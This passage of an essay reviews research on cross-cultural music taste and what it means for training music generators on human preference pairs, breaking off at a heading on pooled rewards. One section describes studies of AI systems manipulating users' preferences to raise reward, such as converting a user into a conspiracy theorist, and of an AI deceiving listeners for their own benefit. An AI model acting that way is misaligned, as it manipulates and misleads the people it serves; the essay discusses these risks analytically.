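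All of this evidence is about hearing, since nobody said which rhythms they enjoyed. But hearing still affects what a rater can contribute. Someone who lacks the Maraka category may not notice that the rhythm has been simplified, much as the Berlin listener may not notice that a makam has been retuned.

Jacoby and colleagues also tested university students and people recruited online. These groups resembled one another across countries more than other groups did, were closer to Americans, and had more similar favourite genres. A developer who hires online raters in 12 countries will therefore probably get less variety than the list of countries suggests.

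### Liking chords

To most Western listeners, C and G played together sound pleasant, or consonant, while C and F sharp sound tense, or dissonant. Experiments published in 2016 cast doubt on the assumption, once held by many scientists, that people are born preferring consonance. The Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon with little exposure to Western music, rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. Bolivian town and city dwellers preferred the consonant ones, though less strongly than Americans did.

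The Tsimane' could hear the difference between consonant and dissonant notes. When the frequencies of two notes form a simple ratio, listeners often hear them fuse into one sound. *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* found similar fusion in Tsimane' and American listeners, but only the Americans showed a preference for consonant pairs. Two groups can therefore hear a chord similarly and still differ in whether they like it.

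Researchers dispute how far this generalises. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* mentions objections to the 2016 work's methods and to the breadth of its conclusion. The review *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition* reports that Western judgements of consonance are very similar to Japanese ones, but not to Indian ones.

For *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians* (2025), McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues returned to the Tsimane' as roads, electricity and mobile phones were reaching some of their villages. They asked 107 villagers about 16 topics, including schooling, Spanish, phones, trade and church hymns, and divided the villagers into two groups at the median score. The villagers then listened to sounds over headphones and said whether they liked or disliked each one, a little or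 a lot.

The better-connected half showed a small preference for consonance, and the researchers detected none in the other half. This doesn't show that the halves differ, because chance could easily produce a gap that size, for both two-note intervals and fuller chords. Better evidence of a difference came from 26 Tsimane' living in the town of San Borja, who clearly preferred consonance. In a related test, the two halves did differ in how much they preferred tones with regular overtones to tones with irregular ones. Contact with the wider world seems to matter, but the survey can't show which part of that contact does.

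All groups liked laughter more than gasps, and smooth tones more than "rough" ones, which have a fast, grating flutter. *Structure of Musical Dislikes* suggests that basic sensory displeasure like this may be a human baseline, while cultural norms influence things like how much emotional intensity people will tolerate. Culture can still affect how people judge rough sounds, as the title of *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* states, and a rater choosing between clips is making a conscious appraisal.

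The intervals people find pleasant also depend on the instrument. A note on a piano or violin contains overtones at roughly whole-number multiples of its main frequency, while gongs and bells have less regular overtones. *Timbral effects on consonance disentangle psychoacoustic mechanisms* (Marjieh, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such differences affect which intervals people like, using 235,440 judgements, mostly from Americans. In most of the experiments, participants rated how pleasant two notes sounded together. The researchers varied the distance between the notes continuously, so they could detect preferences for intervals that fall between those on a piano.

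With ordinary tones, American listeners preferred an octave of almost exactly 12 semitones. When the overtones were spaced further apart, they preferred an octave of 12.8 semitones, which would sound badly out of tune on a piano. The preferences of listeners in South Korea shifted in the same direction.

The team also paired an ordinary tone with an imitation of the bonang, a set of small gongs in the Javanese gamelan. The usual peaks at the major third and perfect fifth disappeared, and new ones appeared at 2.6 and 4.8 semitones. These are close to two steps of the Javanese slendro scale, at about 2.4 and 4.8 semitones. The listeners had probably heard little or no gamelan music.

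This result is partly evidence of commonality across cultures. An American who finds slendro out of tune on a piano may like two of its intervals on a gamelan instrument. But the ratings did not peak at two other steps of the scale, and the test used synthetic note pairs instead of music and had no Javanese listeners. A reward model could learn what "in tune" means from pianos and guitars, then mark down gamelan for intervals that even Western listeners enjoy in that timbre, though nobody has tested whether this happens.

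### Feeling the same emotions

The largest study supporting commonality across cultures, *Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions* (Yurdum, Simson and colleagues, 2026), measured emotional responses to music. Its data came from 124,394 people in 189 countries who played an online game, What's Your Musical Style?, between 2019 and 2026. One set of recordings in the game had 15-second excerpts of 276 songs from the American Billboard charts of 1951 to 2019. The other had 118 songs in languages other than English, recorded in 86 mostly small-scale societies where people sang them for dancing, soothing infants, healing the sick or expressing love.

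Players heard eight unfamiliar songs and, in a later version of the game, also eight popular ones. After each song, the game picked three words from a list of 25, such as "joyful", "tearful" and "dreamy". Players rated from 1 to 4 how strongly the song had made them feel each one, and were instructed to rate their own feelings rather than the emotion the song seemed to express. The researchers then reduced the 25 words to two dimensions, valence (how positive the feeling was) and arousal (how energised the listener felt).

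The team averaged each country's ratings for every song and correlated the averages between pairs of countries. A correlation of 1 means two countries' averages rise and fall together perfectly from song to song. For popular music, the median correlation was 0.70 for valence and 0.93 for arousal. For the unfamiliar songs, it was 0.93 for valence and 0.94 for arousal.

These figures depend on a statistical method for filling in missing ratings, because each player used only three of the 25 words for a song. When the team used only players' actual ratings, grouped into nine emotions, the medians fell to 0.39 for popular music and 0.62 for unfamiliar songs. Yurdum and colleagues think these are probably lower bounds, since averages based on few people are noisy. The country with the fewest players in the popular-music comparison had 434, or about a dozen for each song. The true agreement probably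 lies between the two sets of figures.

*Bodily maps of musical sensations across cultures* also found strong agreement in a smaller comparison of Western and East Asian listeners. The two groups' average ratings for different categories of song correlated at 0.91.

### What a ratio of 12 to 1 means

Yurdum and colleagues also used variance decomposition, which divides the differences among ratings according to their source. With ratings for joy, for example, some songs may get high ratings from nearly everyone, some listeners may rate nearly every song highly, and people in one country may give higher ratings on average than people in another. The method estimates a separate variance for songs, listeners and countries. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a source with twice the spread has four times the variance.

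For valence, the variance between listeners in the same country was 12 times the variance between countries for popular music and 33 times for unfamiliar songs. For arousal, the ratios were 10 and 27. The valence ratios mean that the typical gap between two people in how positive music generally makes them feel is only about 4% larger for popular music, and 1.5% larger for unfamiliar songs, if they come from different countries rather than the same one.

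Differences between songs also outweighed differences between countries. For popular music, the ratio was 4 to 1 for valence and 77 to 1 for arousal. Grouping people by native language instead of country barely changed the conclusion. The same analysis gave very different results for weather stations around the world, where country does matter, so the method can detect large national differences when they exist.

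But the ratio of 12 to 1 is less informative about preference learning than it seems, because the model gave each country the same adjustment for every song. Suppose listeners in one country find song A uplifting and song B dreary, and listeners in another feel the reverse. If both countries give the same average rating, the variance between countries is zero, although they disagree about both songs.

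The adjustment for each listener works the same way. It mostly reflects how high or low a person's ratings are overall, and some people may simply tick "very much" more readily than others. These overall levels cancel out in a preference pair, so someone who finds all music more moving than their neighbour does can still choose the same clip. Preference pairs depend on how people rank the clips, and the correlations between countries are a better guide to whether those rankings differ. They still indicate a lot of agreement, though less for valence in popular music than for anything else.

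### From emotion to taste

Shared emotions may produce shared tastes. Yurdum and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people tend to prefer songs that stir stronger emotions in them. A song that moves listeners in both Brazil and Poland therefore has a better chance of pleasing them all.

The same data could provide a much more direct test of taste. Players said how much they liked each song before they answered questions about emotions, but the team left the answers about liking out of the analysis. Without that test, we can only guess whether countries agree closely on which songs they like, as they did on arousal, or agree less, as they did on valence. The second seems more likely.

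The choice of songs probably made agreement on emotion easier. Players' emotions differed most clearly between lullabies and dance songs, which almost anyone can tell apart by features such as tempo and loudness. The clips in a preference pair are usually much more alike because they share a prompt. People around the world may feel calmer during a lullaby than during a dance song without agreeing on which of two lullabies is better.

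Hardly any of the players would have grown up with the songs from small-scale societies, so the ratio of 33 to 1 mostly describes differences among outsiders. Yurdum and colleagues suggest that agreement may have been so high because cultural differences shrink when everyone is equally unfamiliar with the music. Each unfamiliar song also had almost eight times as many ratings as each popular one, which reduces noise and makes high correlations more likely. These ratings don't show whether the people who sing the songs would feel the same as the players.

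The players were also an unusual sample. They had to read English, half were 22 or younger, more than a third came from the United States, and most had found the music website by word of mouth. Jacoby's results for rhythm suggest that online samples understate the world's diversity, and the same could be true here. Yurdum and colleagues reply that country and language had statistically significant effects, so the sample wasn't uniform. They also found that the players' emotions predicted what other people thought the songs were for, including speakers of other languages and members of three small-scale societies. This is useful support, but guessing a song's purpose is closer to perceiving music than to liking it.

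A developer could reasonably rely on raters from many countries to check whether a clip generated from the prompt "soothing music" is soothing. The study gives much weaker support for using the same raters to decide which soothing clip is best.

### Liking styles, artists and songs

*Universals and Variations in Musical Preferences* (Greenberg, Wride and colleagues, 2022) studied liking itself in 356,649 people. It was measured in two ways, according to the University of Cambridge's *Musical preferences unite personalities across the globe*. About 285,000 people said how much they liked listening to each of 23 genres. The others heard short clips from 16 Western genres and subgenres and rated their reactions. Everyone also filled in a personality questionnaire.

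The links between personality and taste were similar across more than 50 countries. Extraverts tended to like contemporary music, which included rap, electronica and Euro-pop. Conscientious people tended to dislike intense styles such as punk and heavy metal. The link between extraversion and contemporary music was especially strong near the equator, but it was positive elsewhere too.

Personality can be linked to musical taste in the same way in two countries even if one country likes the music more overall. Suppose extraverts in one country rate contemporary music 5 on average and introverts rate it 4, while in another country the averages are 3 and 2. Extraverts rate the music one point higher in both countries, yet introverts in the first like it more than extraverts in the second. Greenberg and colleagues found similar personal differences within many countries, which supports the idea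 that individuals matter but doesn't measure how far apart the countries are.

The study also used only Western music, because it is the most widely heard, so it did not test responses to ghazals or gamelan. Discover magazine points out that the participants were volunteers and that the sample leaned towards Americans.

Asking about genres can also hide differences, since people in two countries may both like pop but prefer quite different singers. *The relation of culture, socio-economics, and friendship to music preferences* compared countries' musical preferences with their scores on cultural dimensions, which summarise a population's values. Countries that were further apart on three of the dimensions, including indulgence and long-term orientation, also differed more in which artists and albums people preferred. These associations were modest, and the study found none for genres.

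*The Effects of Ethnically Congruent Music on Eye Movements and Food Choice* includes a more direct comparison. In this study, 97 Danish and 96 Chinese participants rated how much they liked a Western and an Eastern piece of music. The Danes liked the Western piece more than the Eastern one, and more than the Chinese participants did. The Chinese participants liked the two about equally. This resembles the asymmetry between listeners in Berlin and Istanbul, where both groups are familiar with Western pop but only the Istanbul listeners are familiar with makam. The evidence is weak, though, because so few pieces can't represent either tradition.

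### A generator tested in three countries

*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (Spanio, Zampini and colleagues, 2026) compared reactions to AI-generated music in Argentina, Italy and Japan. The study concerned taste in the literal sense. People tend to associate high notes with sweetness and low notes with bitterness, for example. The team had fine-tuned the public music generator MusicGen to produce music for the prompts "sweet", "sour", "bitter" and "salty", and an earlier test in Italy had favoured the fine-tuned version. The new study had 361 participants, including 90 from the earlier Italian test.

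In each of five trials, participants heard two clips made for the same prompt, one from the original generator and one from the fine-tuned version. They marked their preference on a slider from 0 to 10, where 5 was neutral and higher scores favored the fine-tuned version.

| | Argentina | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 117 | 140 |
| Median preference, all prompts | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
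| Median for "sweet" | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Median for "sour" | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Average age | 42 | 34 | 27 |
| Professional musical experience | 25% | 32.5% | 2% |

Listeners in Argentina and Italy preferred the fine-tuned version, but those in Japan showed no reliable preference. That preference came from the sweet and sour prompts. Listeners in all three countries failed to prefer the fine-tuned version for "salty", which looks like a weakness of the model rather than a cultural difference. A developer who had tested only in Italy would have released the fine-tuned version as an improvement for everyone.

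The difference between countries was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in people's average preferences, and it may not be entirely cultural. The Japanese participants were much younger and had far less musical training, and the comparison of preferences didn't adjust for either. It is also unclear how far the slider measured liking. Spanio and colleagues call the task "model preference" but describe the original Italian version as a test of how well the music matched the taste, so some people may have chosen the clip that sounded sweeter, whether or not they enjoyed it.

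### Correcting for response styles

In a second task, participants rated the fine-tuned clips from 1 to 5 on 12 words, including the four tastes, emotions such as "happy" and "sad", and "hot" and "cold". Such ratings are hard to compare between countries because people use scales differently, whatever they are rating. Some people give high ratings to most things, and some avoid the ends of the scale. Psychologists call these habits response styles.

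The groups used the rating scale differently. Japanese participants gave an average rating of 2.69, compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. They chose a 1 or a 5 only 26% of the time, while the other two groups did so almost half the time.

To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each person's average from each of their ratings, then divided by the spread of that person's ratings. Suppose one listener rates a clip 1 for bitter, 3 for salty and 5 for sweet, and another rates it 3, 4 and 5. If these were their only ratings, both sets would become −1, 0 and 1. The correction treats the two listeners as agreeing because they put the words in the same order with the same relative gaps.

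The overall difference between countries disappeared after the correction, but it had to, because the correction sets every person's average to zero and therefore every country's average too. Spanio and colleagues conclude from this that the difference was mostly a matter of scale use, but the result can't show whether Japanese listeners heard more in the clips or just gave higher numbers. Better evidence for scale use is that Japanese listeners gave higher ratings for positive and negative words alike, since we wouldn't expect someone who really found the music happier to find it sadder as well.

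The correction can reveal differences in pattern, and a few small ones remained. Listeners in all three countries heard soft, smooth clips as sweet. Rough, dissonant clips tended to sound sour to Italians, bitter to Argentines, and both to Japanese listeners. The groups may have heard the same harshness and named it differently, especially since each answered in its own language.

People within each country also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about the tastes was 0.19 in Argentina, 0.17 in Japan and 0.10 in Italy, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

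The team applied this correction to the ratings but not to the slider scores. A habit of staying near the middle of the scale would make a preference look weaker, but it wouldn't move the average past the midpoint of 5. This habit could therefore explain part of the gap between Japan and the other two countries. It less convincingly explains the lack of any preference in Japan, where the estimated average was slightly below 5.

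Preference pairs without a slider avoid most of this problem, because a listener just picks A or B. If ties are allowed, people who dislike taking sides may still call more of them, and developers often discard ties. Ratings from 1 to 5, like those in SongEval, are more vulnerable to it. If a developer collects them in several countries, a song could get a higher average in one country even if nobody there likes it more.

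Comparing clips in pairs also reduces the effect of people's opinions about AI, because a general dislike of AI should lower their liking of both clips by about the same amount. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) had 178 English- and German-speaking listeners rate AI-generated clips. Attitude to AI predicted liking better than any other trait they measured, including personality and musical preferences. They asked about AI after the listening, so enjoying the clips may have improved some people's attitude.

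### Country as a label

A person's country can be a poor guide to their musical experience. When McPherson-McNato and colleagues tested preferences for consonance in Bolivia, people in Santa Cruz, the country's largest city, responded similarly to people in Boston. Residents of the small town of San Borja had a weaker preference, and less connected Tsimane' villagers had no detectable preference. A dataset that labeled all of them "Bolivian" would combine three groups with different preferences and separate the Santa Cruz residents from the Americans they resembled.

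Genre communities also span countries. Jazz musicians in the United States and Britain showed the same strong 3:3:2 category as traditional musicians in Mali and Uruguay. How pleasant people find dissonance also depends on the style of the music and their expertise, according to *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise*. A favourite genre is only a rough guide to a person's taste. *You don’t know a person(’s taste)* surveyed a representative sample of people in Germany and found differences in taste within five popular genres, depending on which subgenres and styles people liked.

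The effect of musical training varies with the task. Jacoby and colleagues found no clear difference in rhythm between players of Western music and non-musicians who listened to it. In the consonance experiments by Marjieh and colleagues, people with more than two years of musical experience drew sharper distinctions between intervals, but their preferences were broadly similar to everyone else's. *Is Harmonicity a Misnomer for Cultural Familiarity in Consonance Preferences?* reports that regular overtones made chords sound more consonant to everyone, and that the effect was stronger in musically sophisticated listeners. Trained raters may therefore give clearer answers about consonance without having very different tastes.

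Age is harder to assess because many samples are young. McPherson-McNato and colleagues cite evidence that Western listeners' preference for consonance grows between childhood and adulthood. In the United States, India and Brazil, Jacoby and colleagues found no significant difference in rhythm between online participants under 35 and those over 35. We can't tell from either result whether a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old would choose the same song.

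Developers still can't safely ignore country. Individual differences average out across many raters, but a difference that all the raters share doesn't. Suppose the variance in opinions of a clip is 12 times as large between individuals as between countries, the same ratio as for felt valence. With 12 raters from one country, the error from picking those particular people is about as large as the error from picking that country. With 300 raters, the error from picking the country has 25 times the variance of the error from picking the people. Hiring more people in the same country would hardly reduce the total error.

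Recruiting raters in several countries is therefore worthwhile, but developers should also ask them better questions about themselves. They could ask which music the raters grew up with, what they listen to now, whether they play music, and how old they are. For a particular tradition, they could also test what raters can recognise. The Malian drummers identified Maraka from a pattern of three clicks, which is better evidence that they can judge its rhythm than where they live.

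## If taste changes with time and exposure, which preferences should count?

A developer who recruits raters in a dozen countries still collects their judgements within a few months, so the preference pairs record taste at only one point in time. Taste has changed a great deal over the centuries. European theorists, for example, took a long time to fully accept an interval that now appears in almost every pop song.

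### The changing status of the third

The interval is the third, the distance from C to E. Medieval scholars inherited the ancient Greek idea that notes are consonant when they form a simple ratio: 2:1 for the octave, 3:2 for the fifth and 4:3 for the fourth. They derived the major third by stacking fifths, which gives 81:64, about a fifth of a semitone wider than the smoother 5:4.

Thirteenth-century theorists commonly classed thirds as imperfect consonances and sixths as discords, and composers usually ended their pieces on octaves and fifths. By 1412 the Italian theorist Prosdocimus de Beldemandis was calling both thirds and sixths consonant. The fourth, however, was no longer considered consonant. *Emergent Dissonance and the Resolution of a Paradox* reports that Prosdocimus counted it as a dissonance, though a milder one than the rest. In 1558 Gioseffo Zarlino gave the thirds simple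 ratios, 5:4 and 6:5, and by 1750 composers were building almost all their chords from thirds.

*Consonance and dissonance in music theory and psychology* (Parncutt and Hair, 2011) draws on a 1988 history by the composer James Tenney, who argued that the meanings of "consonance" and "dissonance" changed along with judgments about which sounds were consonant or dissonant. For early writers on music in several parts, consonance described how two notes sounded together. Later teachers of counterpoint used the concept to decide where an interval could go and what had to follow. In the eighteenth century a single note within a chord could count as the dissonance, and in the nineteenth the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz identified dissonance with roughness.

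If developers had collected preference pairs from trained musicians in 1300, a clip ending on a full major chord would probably have lost to one ending on a bare fifth, and the tuning of the time would have made major endings rarer. A reward model trained on preferences from 1750 would have scored the major ending highly but marked down parallel fifths, which singers had used for centuries but composition teachers by then forbade. It would also have marked down a blues that ends on a seventh chord, because sevenths were supposed to resolve. In 1910, the losing clips would have included Arnold Schoenberg's new pieces, which had no key and left their dissonances unresolved.

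Most listeners never came to love Schoenberg's music the way later listeners came to love the major chord. Parncutt and Hair note that styles that kept the old distinction between consonance and dissonance remained the most popular throughout the twentieth century, although they themselves rank some of the dissonant music among the world's greatest. So we can't tell from a reward model's low score for something new whether listeners will change their minds about it.

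The treatises are also weak evidence of ordinary listeners' taste. Educated men, often churchmen, wrote them, and some were defending a theory of numbers as much as reporting what they heard. The writers also disagreed. Johannes Tinctoris, writing 65 years after Prosdocimus, called the fourth a perfect concord and nine pages later banned it from most uses as "an intolerable discord". An anonymous treatise from the late thirteenth century mentions that musicians in the west of England considered thirds the best concords.

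"Dissonant" did not always mean "unpleasant" either. The theorist Allen Forte held that the technical terms have nothing to do with pleasantness. Tenney replied that the theorists who first formulated tonal harmony thought they did, and Zarlino described consonance as sweet and dissonance as harsh, according to *Sixteenth Century Conception of Harmony*. A reward model based on the treatises of 1300 would be more like SongEval, which has 16 trained annotators, than like a public vote.

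### Hearing the same music again

Individual taste can change within weeks. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Robert Zajonc described it in 1968, but researchers had applied the idea to music long before, according to *Neural Correlates of Familiarity in Music Listening*.

In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde (2017) had people listen to 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts 28 times each over about four weeks. The excerpts covered four levels of complexity, based on ratings by a separate group of musicians. Liking rose steadily at all four levels, contrary to a long-standing theory that people tire of simple music with repetition but come to like complex music more. The best predictor of liking was whether a person had listened to similar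 music before.

The researchers chose excerpts in styles that the participants would find at least superficially familiar, mostly with pop and rock instruments. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether 28 hearings would lead the Berlin listener to like makam. *Atonal Music*, a review, reports that familiarity can increase liking even for dissonant music, so some of the 1910 listeners might have come to like Schoenberg's pieces if they had heard them often enough.

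Other experiments have had mixed results. *The Behavioural Economics of Music* describes one in which repetition made people like emotionally positive music more and emotionally negative music less. In another, it increased liking for familiar pop but not for a little-known classical piece. Madison and Schiölde conclude from earlier work that liking falls mainly when the music is a single melodic line, is synthetic, or is repeated within one session.

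When people are asked to rate music may also matter. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* suggests that ratings tend to fall when people judge items continuously, and to rise when they encounter the items first and judge them later. That work concerns pictures, but paid music raters also judge clip after clip. They may be getting tired of a style that people who hear it occasionally over several weeks are learning to like.

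Exposure affects preference pairs only if it raises liking for some clips more than for others. It probably does, since people hear some music every day and some never. *Listen, Learn, Like!* reports an experiment in which participants preferred the melodies they had heard most often in an earlier phase. They rated the melodies before anyone asked whether they recognised them.

### Music from one's youth

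People keep a lasting preference for music they heard when young. Krumhansl (2017), in *Listening Niches across a Century of Popular Music*, played American hits to 1,899 volunteers born between 1940 and 1999. Each of ten clips combined excerpts from the top song of every year in one decade, from the 1910s to the 2000s. On average, the volunteers most liked music that was popular when they were about 20. A curve based only on how old each birth-decade group was when the music was popular accounted for 62% of the variation in average liking across groups and decades of music.

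The peak around early adulthood was weaker for people born from 1970 onwards, who also favoured music from the 1940s, 1960s and 1980s over the decades in between. In an earlier study, Krumhansl and a colleague found that young adults liked the music of the 1980s, when their parents were young. The larger survey confirmed the early-adulthood peak, but its overall test for a special preference for 1980s music was not significant.

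The effects of youth and familiarity are difficult to separate in the survey, because average liking and recognition had a correlation of 0.92. The survey also compared people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people as they aged. *Revisiting the musical reminiscence bump* discusses two explanations for why people are drawn to music from their youth. They may associate it with memories of that period, or adolescents may find music more rewarding in the first place.

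Either way, a developer who hires mostly 20-year-olds as raters will probably get a reward model that favours recent styles. If teenagers now hear a lot of AI-generated music, they may be nostalgic for it at 50. No one can have tested this yet, because anyone who grew up with today's generators is still too young.

### Seeing what other people chose

Other people's choices can affect which music succeeds. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this with Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website for teenagers. They chose songs to hear from a list of titles and bands, rated each song from one to five stars, and could then download it.

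Some participants made these decisions without information about anyone else. The rest could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. Every world had the same songs and the same kinds of people, so differences in the final rankings could only come from chance and from people influencing one another.

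Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and unpopular songs took a smaller share. Which songs succeeded also varied more between worlds than between groups of independent listeners. Both effects grew in a second experiment, where the site listed songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

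*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

Music Lab measured success more directly than taste. Participants chose what to listen to, so a high download count may have brought a song more listeners without making any of them enjoy it more. Salganik and colleagues point out that their site lacked marketing, critics and conversations between friends, which probably make social influence stronger in real life.

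AI Test Kitchen's users compared two new clips with no download counts, so other listeners' choices could hardly have influenced theirs. Such influence can still reach a generator through its training recordings, since a corpus of existing songs contains many imitations of whatever happened to become a hit. A developer who used play counts instead of preference pairs would treat that luck as evidence of quality.

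### The feedback loop

Preference learning could make changes in taste self-reinforcing. If a generator produces a lot of one style, people hear more of it, come to like it more, and choose it more often as raters. Developers then train the next generator on those choices. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025) argues that uniform output from generators, together with recommendation systems that keep offering familiar music, narrows what listeners prefer.

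The evidence is stronger for some links than for others. There is good evidence that generators favour some styles. Solak's team found that Mureka's versions of several local genres were closer to pop and rock than to real music in those genres. A small KL penalty can also narrow the range of a generator's output within a single training run.

How AI output affects what people listen to is less certain. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) tested volunteers, initially recruited from a Brazilian university, and online crowdworkers. Listeners did no better than chance at telling an AI song from a human one when the two were paired at random, but they could tell them apart when the songs were very similar. People can therefore hear AI music without knowing it, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it they hear or what it replaces.

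The exposure experiments support the next step, from hearing music to liking it, but they mostly used human recordings or simple melodies. Knowing that music is AI-generated might weaken or reverse the effect. Some listeners in Stammer and colleagues' survey rejected AI music regardless of how it sounded, saying, for example, that it lacked a soul or that it "undermines and abuses artists".

The last link follows from the method, because a reward model learns whatever choices its raters make. But nobody seems to have tracked the same listeners across several versions of a generator to test whether the full loop occurs. Songs alone would be weak evidence of it, because popular music was becoming more uniform before modern generators existed. Madison and Schiölde cite research that found this trend since the 1960s in timbre and in movement between pitches.

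Generators could become steadily more uniform without any change in listeners' tastes. Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of styles A and B, raters choose A 60% of the time, and developers tune with β at 0.5. The formula for the ideal tuned generator then gives 69% of its output in style A. The table shows the share of A from a second generator, depending on its training recordings and on whether exposure has changed the raters' choices.

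| Second generator learns from | Raters still choose A 60% of the time | Raters now choose A 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The original recordings | 69% | 78% |
| The first generator's output | 84% | 89% |

In this example, training on the first generator's output raises the share of A from 69% to 84% without any change in taste. To detect a change in taste, developers would need new raters to judge the same clips each year. If the choices shifted, developers could compare people who hear a lot of AI music with people who hear little.

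Past changes in taste give some reason to doubt that the loop would continue forever. Composers kept using thirds and sixths until theorists accepted them, and styles that dominate pop often fall out of fashion within a few years. But those changes depended on someone making music that didn't yet fit prevailing taste. A generator tuned strongly on present choices will rarely make such music, so its listeners will have fewer chances to get used to it.

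### Preferences that an AI can change

Some philosophers doubt that a preference should count fully if circumstances produced it in the wrong way. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, and people form them when they unknowingly stop wanting what they can't have. Someone who has tried both options and settled on one will usually keep that preference when both are available again, whereas an adaptive preference may disappear once the other option becomes available.

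A soukous fan whose generator only makes international pop with a Congolese guitar might decide, out of sour grapes, that soukous was never very good. Or the fan might come to enjoy the pop version through repeated listening, without thinking any less of soukous. The preference pairs could look the same in both cases. One possible test, based on Elster's distinction, is to give the fan good examples of both styles for a few weeks and ask again.

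Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical account of preferences that an AI can change. Standard methods use one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ, the person's state of mind, so that the total reward over *H* steps might be:

$$r(x_1;\theta_1) + r(x_2;\theta_2) + \cdots + r(x_H;\theta_H)$$

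Here *x* stands for the situation and the AI's action at each step, and *r* is the reward as the person would judge it in that state of mind. An action can change θ as well as the situation, so an AI can sometimes get a higher total reward by changing the person's preferences than by satisfying their original ones.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. The total is zero after two exposures and 100 after three, so an AI that maximizes the total over three or more steps will convert Bob despite his initial objection.

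Training a generator on separate preference pairs creates no comparable incentive to change people's taste, because each reward depends on one clip and not on what the listener will like next month. Any change in taste from hearing its music is a side effect. The incentive could arise if a streaming service generated its own songs and trained the system to maximise listening over months. The service might then benefit from accustoming people to music that is cheap to make and easily satisfies them. Training only for short-term rewards would not remove every problem, since Carroll and colleagues show that clickbait can be rewarded immediately while damaging trust later.

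### Four possible targets

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose actions may change people's preferences. Four correspond roughly to choices a music developer could make.

| What the developer aims for | Closest objective in Carroll and colleagues | Weakness they identify |
|---|---|---|
| Present liking | Judge everything by the person's initial preferences | May lock those preferences in |
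| Liking after repeated listening | Judge everything by the person's final preferences | Rewards any influence that leaves the person satisfied |
| Preferences endorsed on reflection | Judge everything by one privileged set of preferences | Someone has to choose which set |
| Preferences formed without the system | Judge by the preferences people would have developed without the AI | Gives up improvements that the AI could have brought about |

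What people like now is the easiest preference to measure, and often the right one to use. Someone who wants a song for a party on Saturday needs guests to enjoy it then. But a person's choice between two short clips, each heard once, may poorly predict which song they will still play in a month.

A developer aiming for liking after repeated listening could play raters both clips in a pair equally often for several weeks, then ask them to choose again. Equal exposure is essential because Madison and Schiölde's results suggest that liking will rise for most clips, so a developer who repeated only the favoured clip could make almost any product look good. David Hume considered a much longer period, treating admiration that lasts for centuries as a sign of a work's merit.

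The paternalism objection is that when a user dislikes a song, the developer shouldn't replace that judgment with the one the user might give after 28 hearings, because the user asked for music they like. The objection is much weaker if the developer uses ratings from repeated listening only to choose between songs that users already like about equally.

What people want on reflection can also conflict with what they choose in the moment. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. A listener might want to learn to enjoy jazz but skip it every evening. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should serve what people aspire to when they reflect, because approval in the moment rewards flattery and other things people say they don't want.

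Their proposal works best for questions that can be settled by something other than the person's approval. They would require AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and leave wide room for different values within those limits, but none of those requirements favours jazz over pop. A developer who decides that a listener's ambition to enjoy jazz is more authentic than their habit of skipping it is choosing between two sides of that person. The stated ambition may also reflect what the listener thinks a cultured person should like. It is safer to let listeners set such a goal themselves and change it when they want to.

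Kazeev and Phan also warn that an AI trained for good outcomes could learn to deceive people for their own benefit. For instance, a system trained to keep someone listening to unfamiliar music might exaggerate how much other people loved it. Music Lab suggests this could work, at least for getting people to try a song. Kazeev and Phan would rule out such deception however much the listener later enjoyed the music.

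The hardest target to measure is what people would have liked without the system. Old preference pairs help, as do ratings from people who hear little AI music, but those people may differ in other ways. There is no natural taste to recover, since radio, parents, churches and record companies influenced everyone's preferences before generators did. It would be condescending to tell someone who sincerely loves AI-generated songs that their preference doesn't count because of where it came from. Elster's test is fairer to them because it depends on whether they still prefer those songs when they have access to the alternatives.

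Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that allows an AI to influence people only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no AI. In their examples, this often leaves the AI unable to do anything. The objective would permit more in music, because a listener can usually ignore a suggestion easily. A generator could deliver the song someone asked for and offer a less familiar version next to it. The second version would give people whose taste was changing something new to try, and would take a moment's attention from those who wanted only the familiar song.

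## What happens when different listeners' preferences are pooled into one score?

Most developers who tune a music generator on human choices fit one reward model to all the choices, regardless of who made them. The model gives each clip a single score, called a pooled reward. This score will be close to each rater's own opinion if the raters share a taste and their choices differ only because of haste or mood. But if the raters belong to groups with opposite tastes, the score may favor one group's taste over the other's.

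### A majority of 70%

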